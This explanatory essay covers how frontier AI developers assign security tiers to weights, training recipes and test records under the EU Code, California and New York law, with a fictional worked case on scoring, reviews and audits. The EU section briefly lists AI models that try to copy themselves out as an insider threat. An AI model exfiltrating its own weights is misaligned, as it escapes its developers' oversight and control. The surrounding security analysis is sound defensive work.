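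SenL's contributors have described its levels both as levels for people and as levels for assets. The draft assigns levels to positions, but Luis Cosio, one of its authors, posting on Hacker News as luiscosio, described SenL as a way to label assets (weights, training data, evaluation sets, agent tools and so on) and tie each label to rules about who may use them and where.

A company needs both tiers for assets and levels for people. An asset's tier is based on what would happen if it leaked, while a person's level is based on how thoroughly the company has checked them and what they have agreed to. SenL-4 alone doesn't entitle someone to open a file, because they must also need it for their work. Some people need a higher level than what they read would suggest, such as an administrator who never opens research documents but may be able to grant access to all of them.

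A developer can move a model to a higher tier in an afternoon, but vetting staff for that tier takes far longer. If 60 people work on the model and only 20 have the vetting that the new tier requires, the other 40 lose access that day. A developer should therefore vet staff for the tier it expects its next model to need.

The SenL scheme shares the usual bias towards weights. According to the draft's summary, a job's level rises with access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure. A researcher who knows a whole training recipe but never handles weights could therefore get too low a level. A developer that adopts the scheme should add knowledge of its own most valuable insights to the criteria.

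### What the EU Code asks developers to secure

The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice or by other means. The obligations took effect in August 2025. The European Commission starts enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

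The Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the part most relevant to protection tiers. A developer that signs it promises adequate cybersecurity for its models and their physical infrastructure throughout each model's life, until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A closed model therefore still needs protection after launch, even if it has served customers for years.

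The developer must also name the attackers it intends to stop, and the Code sets a minimum. The list must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure. Apart from the currency, this is almost identical to RAND's description of OC3. The list must also include insiders, which the Code defines broadly to cover senior managers, senior researchers, industrial spies hired as staff, AI models that try to copy themselves out, and accidental leaks. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which left out sophisticated insiders, would not have met this minimum by itself. The Code mentions "other expected threat actors" but not states. A developer whose models would interest a foreign government should probably expect that government to be a threat, though the Code leaves that judgement to the developer.

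Most of the specific measures concern "unreleased model parameters" (weights). Developers keep a register of every device and place that holds a copy, encrypt the copies, and decrypt them only into non-persistent memory. They check at least every six months who and what may use the weights, and they run background checks on anyone who might get access. The register is the most useful of these measures for assigning tiers, because developers cannot apply a tier's protections to a copy they don't know about. Developers can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

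The Code also comes closer than any US law to requiring tiers. For each of the main risks, the developer must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then describe the security it would need at each level and estimate when it will pass the highest level any of its models has reached. The developer can use this forecast to start building its next tier before it has a model that needs it.

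The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The principle is sound but hard to apply. Suppose a closed model scores 60 in biology and 60 in hacking, while one open-weight model scores 70 and 50 and another scores 50 and 70. Neither open model beats the closed one at both, so on a strict reading the exemption doesn't apply, even though a thief could get better capabilities in each field by downloading both open models. On a looser reading that compares overall ability, the exemption could cover a model that is mediocre at most things but exceptionally dangerous in biology. Wrongly exempting that model is much worse than protecting one unnecessarily, so a developer should use the strict reading. The Code helps a little by comparing single versions of models, so a version with extra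 biological training isn't exempt just because the ordinary version is.

No measures are specific to algorithmic insights, though general precautions such as strong passwords and staff training protect them incidentally. The definition of stolen weights also mentions a model's "associated assets" but doesn't specify what they are.

The Code requires developers to write down some of their insights. Before or shortly after a model goes on sale, the developer must give the EU's AI Office a report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report covers security measures, random samples from dangerous-capability tests, and the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months. It may also have to summarise a new architecture that makes models much more efficient. The AI Office has a legal duty of confidentiality, but the company's own copy combines test transcripts,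 plans, insights and defences in one document, so it belongs in the same tier as its most sensitive content. The same rule applies to the detailed description of the model's architecture, which the developer must keep for at least ten years after the model goes on sale.

### "Unreleased" weights in California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and update it at least once a year. Among other things, they must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarizes it. This requirement is much less specific than the EU's. It covers insiders, but it doesn't list controls or say how capable an attacker developers must be able to stop, so a developer could meet it whether its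 defenses are meant to stop foreign armies or only amateurs.

"Unreleased" may refer to weights that the developer has not published, which would include those of nearly every commercial closed model. It may instead refer to the weights of models that the developer has not yet launched, in which case the duty would end at launch, even though the weights would be just as easy to steal as before. The first reading makes more sense and matches the point at which the EU's duty ends. Developers lose little by adopting this reading, because they would want to protect those weights anyway.

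New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duty in nearly the same words, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment changed which models the act covers. As first signed, the act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to smaller models distilled from them if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version uses California's definition. A frontier model is now any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations,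 as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

Removing the distillation clause was a step backwards for security. A developer might spend $10 million distilling its best model into one small enough to steal in an afternoon. The first version of the act would have covered the small model, but the final version covers it only if its own training exceeds the compute threshold. The old clause was imperfect, since some distillation costs far less than $5 million, but it addressed the risk that a small model can inherit dangerous abilities from a large one.

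Both states also use a revenue test of more than $500 million a year, according to BillTrack50 for California and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) for New York. A start-up with billions in investment and a frontier model but no product to sell would fall below it. New York's act also doesn't treat companies that only host other people's models as frontier developers, even though a cloud provider may hold complete copies of the weights, so the developer has to write the tier's requirements into its hosting contract.

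In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### What each set of rules reaches

| | Draft SL5 standard | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Nobody; developers can volunteer | Developers that sign; the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations |
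| Attackers | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | At least professional criminal groups and insiders | "Internal or external parties" |
| Algorithmic insights | Named as critical assets | No specific measures | No duty in the weight-security clause |
| Closed weights already serving customers | Yes, if the developer designates the model | Yes, until it publishes or deletes them | Depends on what "unreleased" means |
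| Small but capable models | Yes, if the developer designates them | Not presumed to be covered below 10²⁵ operations | Not below 10²⁶ operations |

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption but not under either state law. Both thresholds have the faults of any limit based on compute. The experts who led the work on the Code assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the EU's threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability.

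The lack of rules for insights is easier to defend than the lack of rules for small models, because an insight is hard to define in a statute and trade secret law already gives its owner a reason to protect it and a remedy if it is stolen. But that remedy addresses the owner's loss. None of these legal duties requires a developer to guard an inexpensive method for extracting weapons knowledge from open-weight models as carefully as it guards its own model weights.

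### Proposals before Congress

Federal proposals also concentrate on models. In early December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Those powers would not by themselves require developers to protect training recipes or test transcripts.

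Policy researchers have asked for more than standards and laws require. *After Mythos*, a national security policy plan from the think tank IAPS, lists algorithmic insights, training data and physical infrastructure alongside model weights as assets adversaries could exploit. It argues that most frontier companies are vulnerable to capable states and criminals.

Other proposals deal with staff. ClearanceJobs describes an intelligence authorization bill that would direct the head of US intelligence to work with AI developers and researchers, and it expects vetting to become more central as a result. Government help of this kind could address one of the SL5 Task Force's main doubts. Just Security suggests that AI companies adapt the technology control plans that firms in other industries use to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. These plans suit protection tiers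 because they have to link specific people to specific assets.

Voluntary standards may affect developers sooner than any of these bills. The US standards agency, NIST, has drafted guidance on securing AI data centres that is voluntary for private companies. But the legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* points out that NIST's security publications have been turning into regulatory expectations for more than a decade. The SL5 draft is written as additions to NIST's main catalogue of security controls, so a regulator that already relies on the catalogue could adopt parts of the draft without writing a new standard.

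## Assigning the tiers and keeping them right: a worked case

Northmere, a fictional company whose figures are also invented, has finished its inventory and must now assign ten assets to tiers. It numbers its tiers 2 to 5 to match RAND's scales, so an asset in tier 4 must withstand an OC4 attacker. It has no tier 1 because AI tools now let amateurs attack like professionals.

### Ten assets and three scores

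Northmere gives each asset three scores from 1 to 5.

The harm score covers marginal risk to people outside the company. An asset scores 1 if its theft would hurt almost no one, 3 if it would seriously hurt some people (for instance, by exposing their medical conversations), and 5 if it could contribute to mass deaths or help a thief build models that could.

The replacement score reflects what a rival would have to spend to get an equivalent without stealing the asset. A score of 1 means less than $1 million, and each further point means ten times more, so 5 means over $1 billion.

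The lead-time score runs from 1, for less than a month, to 5, for more than a year.

| Asset | Harm | Replacement | Lead time | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that speeds up AI research | 5 | 5 | 4 | A thief could use it at once to build more dangerous models |
| Public flagship | 4 | 5 | 3 | Without safeguards, it helps hackers more than any open-weight model does |
| Two-year-old large model | 1 | 1 | 1 | Anyone can download its equal, and newer models don't share its design |
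| Small model with strong biology skills | 5 | 1 | 1 | It could help amateurs make a weapon, but gives rivals no lead |
| Training recipe | 3 | 4 | 5 | A rival would need about $400 million of experiments to find it |
| Serving code | 1 | 3 | 3 | It cuts the computing bill, but rivals have versions of their own |
| Product code | 1 | 2 | 1 | Any competent software company could write something similar |
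| Preference dataset | 1 | 2 | 2 | A rival could commission its own for $8 million |
| Records of dangerous test answers | 5 | 2 | 1 | They contain correct weapons advice that works without the model |
| Release plan | 1 | 1 | 2 | A rival could time its own launch to spoil Northmere's |

The two-year-old model scores 1 for replacement even though it cost $300 million to train, because a rival can now get its equal free.

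The biology model can score high on added danger even though a rival could replace it for less than $1 million. The rival employs biologists and already has suitable data, but the people most likely to misuse the model have neither.

Whoever reviews the scores next year will need the reasons for them. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes a check of nine classification guides, which tell US officials how to label their agency's information. Only one had no deficiencies, and three either gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the user.

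### Why the mean fails

Northmere first tries averaging the three scores and rounding to the nearest tier, with tier 2 as the minimum. The biology model gets (5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2.33, the same as the serving code, so it goes into tier 2. A model that could help an amateur make a weapon would then have protection meant to stop one professional hacker looking for an easy target.

The mean fails because it lets low commercial value cancel out danger. An asset that scores 5 for harm needs at least 9 of the 10 points available on the other two scores to reach tier 5. The research model has exactly 9. If rivals caught up a little and its lead-time score fell from 4 to 3, it would drop to tier 4, even if a thief could still do as much damage with it.

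Averaging the scores also misrepresents the losses they stand for. Each extra point on the replacement-cost scale means a tenfold higher cost. Suppose the other two scales work the same way, so that scores of 5, 1 and 1 stand for losses of 100,000, 10 and 10 units. The average loss is then 33,340 units, which corresponds to a score of about 4.5, whereas the average of the scores is 2.33. The total of three losses is at most three times the largest, which adds less than half a point to the highest score. Taking the highest score therefore comes much closer to adding up the damage than taking the mean does.

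### Why the highest score sends too much to the top

The US government uses a highest-score rule for information that is sensitive but not classified. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), agencies rate the possible damage from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. For each of the three, a computer system gets the highest rating given to any kind of information it holds. In one of NIST's examples, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality, and routine administrative records, rated low, so the whole system is rated moderate for confidentiality.

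FIPS 199 keeps its three ratings separate. Northmere needs a single tier, so it takes the highest of an asset's three scores. The biology model and the test records now go to tier 5, as they should. But the flagship and the training recipe go there too, only because they would be expensive to replace or would give a rival a long lead.

NIST's top rating has the same weakness. It covers both "major financial loss" and loss of life, so an agency could give a costly accident and a fatal one the same rating. The argument for taking the highest score depends on a 5 meaning equally serious damage on every scale, but losing a year's lead over a competitor is less serious than a mass poisoning.

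The difference matters to the people who work with these assets. Suppose 60 employees need direct access to the research model's weights, 250 to the flagship's, 120 to the recipe, 10 to the biology model and 15 to the test records. If no one is on two lists, the highest-score rule requires 455 people to go through tier 5 vetting, accept its travel limits and work in isolated rooms. If the flagship and the recipe are left out of tier 5, the number falls to 85.

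### Letting only harm open the top tier

Northmere can repair the rule by changing one thing:

- If the harm score is 5, the asset goes to tier 5.
- Otherwise, it goes to the tier matching its highest score, but no lower than 2 and no higher than 4.

Commercial value can now raise an asset to tier 4 but never to tier 5.

| Asset | Mean score | Tier by mean | Tier by highest score | Tier after the repair |
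|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | 4.67 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flagship | 4.00 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Two-year-old model | 1.00 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Biology model | 2.33 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Training recipe | 4.00 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Serving code | 2.33 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Product code | 1.33 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference dataset | 1.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test records | 2.67 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Release plan | 1.33 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The training recipe is the hardest case. A government with enough chips could use a stolen recipe to build its own version of the research model, which could eventually harm the public as well as Northmere. Northmere gives the recipe a harm score of 3 because the thief would also need data, skilled staff and many months of work. If Northmere came to believe that the recipe alone would let a reckless rival build such a model quickly, the harm score would be 5 and the recipe would belong in tier 5. The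 rule allows this change, but only if someone makes the case for it.

It also tempts teams to exaggerate harm to get the best protection for their work. Anyone who proposes a 5 should therefore write down who could get hurt, how a thief would hurt them, and why the thief couldn't do the same with an open-weight model. Northmere can also let managers raise an asset's tier above the rule's result if they record why. FIPS 199 allows something similar. In another of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system rates low for confidentiality under the rule, and managers raise it to moderate because a leak could reveal how the system works.

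Four tiers are enough for Northmere to protect its training recipe differently from both the biology model and the product code. With only two, it would have to treat the recipe like one or the other, and either would be a serious mistake. Fewer tiers would mean fewer arguments about borderline cases, and there is a precedent for using two. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the US president, proposed only two categories of classified information in *Recommendations for Transforming the Security Classification System*, with protection matched to the expected harm. It is hard to see what a fifth tier would add for Northmere.

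### The finished tiers

| Tier | Assets | Attacker it must stop | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Research model, biology model, test records | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | Head of catastrophic risk | 15 January 2027 |
| 4 | Flagship, training recipe | OC4: leading state-sponsored groups | Head of research | 1 March 2027 |
| 3 | Serving code | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Head of infrastructure | 1 June 2027 |
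| 2 | Two-year-old model, product code, preference dataset, release plan | OC2: professional hackers looking for easy targets | Head of product | 1 December 2027, or launch day for the release plan |

The higher tiers get earlier reviews because their protection costs the most and mistakes there do the most damage.

Like other frontier companies, Northmere probably can't stop the attackers in the top two rows yet. So for each asset, the register should record both the strongest attacker it can withstand today and the strongest it should withstand. Northmere can use the gaps between the two to decide where to spend its security budget first. Until it closes them, the company can keep very few copies of the research model and delete the biology model as soon as the tests that need it are over.

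Putting the biology model and the test records in tier 5 adds little burden, since only 25 people use them. Most of the tier's burden comes from the research model.

Northmere also has to keep the tiers on separate machines. If it stored a test record on the same server as its product code, it would have to protect the whole server at tier 5. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-tier scheme for sensitive research data that avoids this problem. Software sets up a separate computing environment for each project, with security to match the project's tier.

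Arenas and colleagues assign a tier to each phase of a project, not to a dataset, because the sensitivity of the data depends on what researchers combine it with and what they do to it. While Northmere is collecting its preference dataset, for example, the files include the raters' names and bank details, so the harm score is 3 and the work belongs in tier 3. Once someone has removed those details, work on the dataset can move to tier 2.

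### Events that should trigger a review

A calendar catches slow changes, but some events can make a tier wrong overnight.

New capability tests can raise a harm score. Suppose Northmere gives its flagship model better tools in February and finds that the model can now break into well-defended systems without help. The harm score rises from 4 to 5 and the model moves to tier 5. Only 85 people are vetted for that tier, so at least 165 of the 250 who use the weights lose access.

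An open-weight release can lower another model's harm score without changing its tier. If the released model matched the original flagship at hacking but was worse at most other things, the flagship's harm score might fall from 4 to 2. Its replacement score would still be 5, so the flagship would stay in tier 4. The review would still be worthwhile because it would establish that the remaining reason for secrecy was commercial, and the reason determines who may lower the tier later.

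If a rival published the main idea behind the training recipe, Northmere would have little reason to restrict documents explaining it. Northmere should then split the entry, move the published part out of the tiers, and rescore the unpublished settings. Those settings might still give a rival a three-month lead, which would put them in tier 3.

Leaks need more care. If a thief steals the serving code but keeps it secret, Northmere still has good reason to keep it from everyone else. The code should keep its tier until Northmere has confirmed that anyone can get a complete copy. The review should also cover assets that the leaked code would help someone steal, since some of those may need to move up.

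### Who may lower a tier

Raising an asset's tier should be easy. Any employee at Northmere can move an asset to a higher tier immediately, but the change lapses after ten working days unless the owner confirms it. A false alarm therefore causes two weeks of inconvenience.

Lowering a tier is harder, and the requirements depend on the reason for the tier. If the reason is commercial, the owner can decide alone. If it is harm, the head of catastrophic risk must agree after seeing new test results, and someone from outside that department must also agree. The second signature matters because people seldom like to admit that their own label is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of “Properly Classified” Information* (2016) makes a similar argument about government secrets. It proposes a formal procedure for reconsidering some properly classified information and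 argues that the agency that classified it should not have sole control of the decision.

Staff also need a way to challenge a label. US agencies must answer an official's formal challenge in writing within 60 days, according to CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), a review of 13 agencies by their internal watchdogs. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* adds that a panel drawn from several agencies rules on appeals. Sixty days is too slow for a company whose secrets may last only a few months. Northmere could answer challenges within ten working days and send appeals to three senior people from other departments.

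People may rarely use a right to challenge labels. In a Pentagon survey that CIGIE describes, 83 per cent of 1,988 people who classified documents knew that the department encouraged challenges, but only 135 of them, about 7 per cent, had ever made one. Most labels may have been right, or challenging a wrong one may have been more trouble than it was worth. Their incentives suggest the second explanation. The law allows cash awards for accurate classification, but none of the watchdogs found an agency that had rewarded staff for it or punished anyone for a bad decision, so an official who labels a document too high risks very little.

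For this reason, Northmere shouldn't rely on people to ask for lower labels. Under Obama's executive order, historically valuable records are declassified automatically after 25 years, with some exceptions, even if nobody has reviewed them. Northmere can do the same with a much shorter deadline. If the owner of a commercial secret ignores two reminders and the review date passes, the asset drops one tier. This will occasionally expose a secret that is still valuable, but dropping only one tier limits the loss, and the owner can prevent it by writing a sentence. Tiers based on harm should never lapse this way, because correct weapons advice is still dangerous after a missed review.

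### Sampling the labels

Northmere also needs an auditor to check whether staff are applying the tiers correctly. Government audits have found many errors, though most were minor. The Information Security Oversight Office found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent of the 161 classified documents it reviewed in fiscal year 2024, most often a missing list of sources. In 2013, the Pentagon's inspector general found discrepancies in 70 per cent of 220 documents but judged only 23, about 10 per cent, to be misclassified or over-classified, according to CIGIE. In 2016, the Energy Department's watchdog found major errors, such as over-classification, in 17 of 232 documents and lesser marking errors in 153. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information*, from 2006, questioned the classification of a larger share, 26 per cent of 111 Pentagon documents, though GAO did not choose them at random.

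These figures may understate over-classification. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* points out that over-classification has no generally accepted definition, so the Pentagon's inspector general mainly checked whether officials had followed the procedure. Officials can correctly follow an overcautious guide and still classify a document that doesn't need to be secret. Northmere's auditor should therefore have a second person score the asset from scratch without seeing its existing label. If the new scores often disagree with the labels, either the staff need training or the scoring rules are unclear.

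The choice of sample matters as much as its size. CIGIE describes several samples that could not have given a fair picture:

- The State Department checked 160 Confidential and Secret documents but no Top Secret ones.
- The Energy Department reviewed 140 finished intelligence reports and no emails, although emails accounted for 90 per cent of its classification decisions.
- At the US Agency for International Development, the inspection team included the officer responsible for making sure that staff followed the rules.

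Northmere's auditor should come from outside the security team and draw separate random samples from each tier, covering chat messages, code and transcripts as well as formal documents.

The auditor should also sample a fixed number of files from each tier, not a fixed percentage. The Information Security Oversight Office aims to check about 1 per cent of the documents in which an agency reuses information that is already classified. If Northmere's tier 5 contained 400 files, 1 per cent would be four files. If 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, a sample of four would miss every error 81 per cent of the time, while a sample of 60 would do so only about 5 per cent of the time. Checking 60 files from each tier, or 240 in all, would take a small team a few days.

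Random samples are much worse at finding secrets in places that should contain none. If one chat message in 1,000 reveals part of the recipe, a sample of 60 has only a 6 per cent chance of including such a message. The auditor should instead search chat archives and shared folders for the specific facts listed in the inventory.

When the auditor finds a wrong label, the next step is to find out how it got there. The State Department's watchdog found one over-classified document among 34. An employee who had not taken the mandatory training had copied the label from an earlier telegram, although the new one contained nothing classified. If an error came from a template or an old file, correcting one document will not prevent the next mistake.

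### Signs that the tiers are failing

Over-classification is hard to reverse once established, so a company has a better chance of fixing it if it notices the problem early. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) still treats over-classification as a priority, decades after official commissions first complained about it. The report also describes a panel at which board members discussed how it slows the sharing of intelligence.

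The easiest sign to measure is an oversized top tier. Northmere starts with three assets and 85 people in tier 5. If the number of people passes 150 without a new dangerous model to explain it, someone should review the list. That threshold should not be a cap, because a cap would force the company to remove one dangerous asset from the tier whenever it built another. An oversized tier does harm beyond its cost. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), drawing on a US government commission, warns that excessive secrecy dilutes the meaning of labels and undermines respect for security procedures.

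Northmere should also worry if nobody ever lowers a label. If tier 4 eventually holds 40 algorithmic insights and each stays valuable for a year on average, about ten should leave the tier every quarter. If none has left for six months, the owners are probably renewing labels without thinking.

A related sign is that people have stopped making classification decisions or using the guide. The Information Security Oversight Office visited one agency where four officials had the power to classify information but had not made a classification decision in nearly 15 years. The agency had an acceptable guide, but none of the employees interviewed knew it existed. Northmere can check for this by asking a few engineers each quarter to find the entry for something they are working on.

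The most dangerous sign is work moving to channels without labels. Researchers may start discussing results in a private messaging app, or activity in the approved repository may drop while its project continues. Arenas and colleagues use the term "workaround breach" for cases where well-meaning people get round security they see as an obstacle, for example by copying data to their own devices. They argue that systematic over-classification therefore increases the risk to data.

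Suppose, for example, that Northmere moves its training recipe from tier 4 to tier 5, which by itself cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5 to 2 per cent. In response, 12 of the 120 people who use the recipe start keeping notes on their own laptops. If each of them has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing the notes to a thief, the chance that at least one does is about 11 per cent, so the move raises the total risk of theft from 5 to about 13 per cent.

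Nobody has published good figures on how often this happens at AI companies. Government records show that secrets often end up in the wrong place. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* reports that the US agency that oversees contractors' security recorded 815 violations in fiscal year 2025, nearly 60 per cent of them "data spills". The records don't show what caused the spills, but some were probably workarounds and others simple slips.

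When Northmere finds a workaround, it should first ask what the researcher was trying to do. If the approved route takes four days and a private message takes ten seconds, punishing one person will mostly teach the others to hide their messages better. The company should speed up the approved route or, if the material doesn't need its tier, lower the tier.
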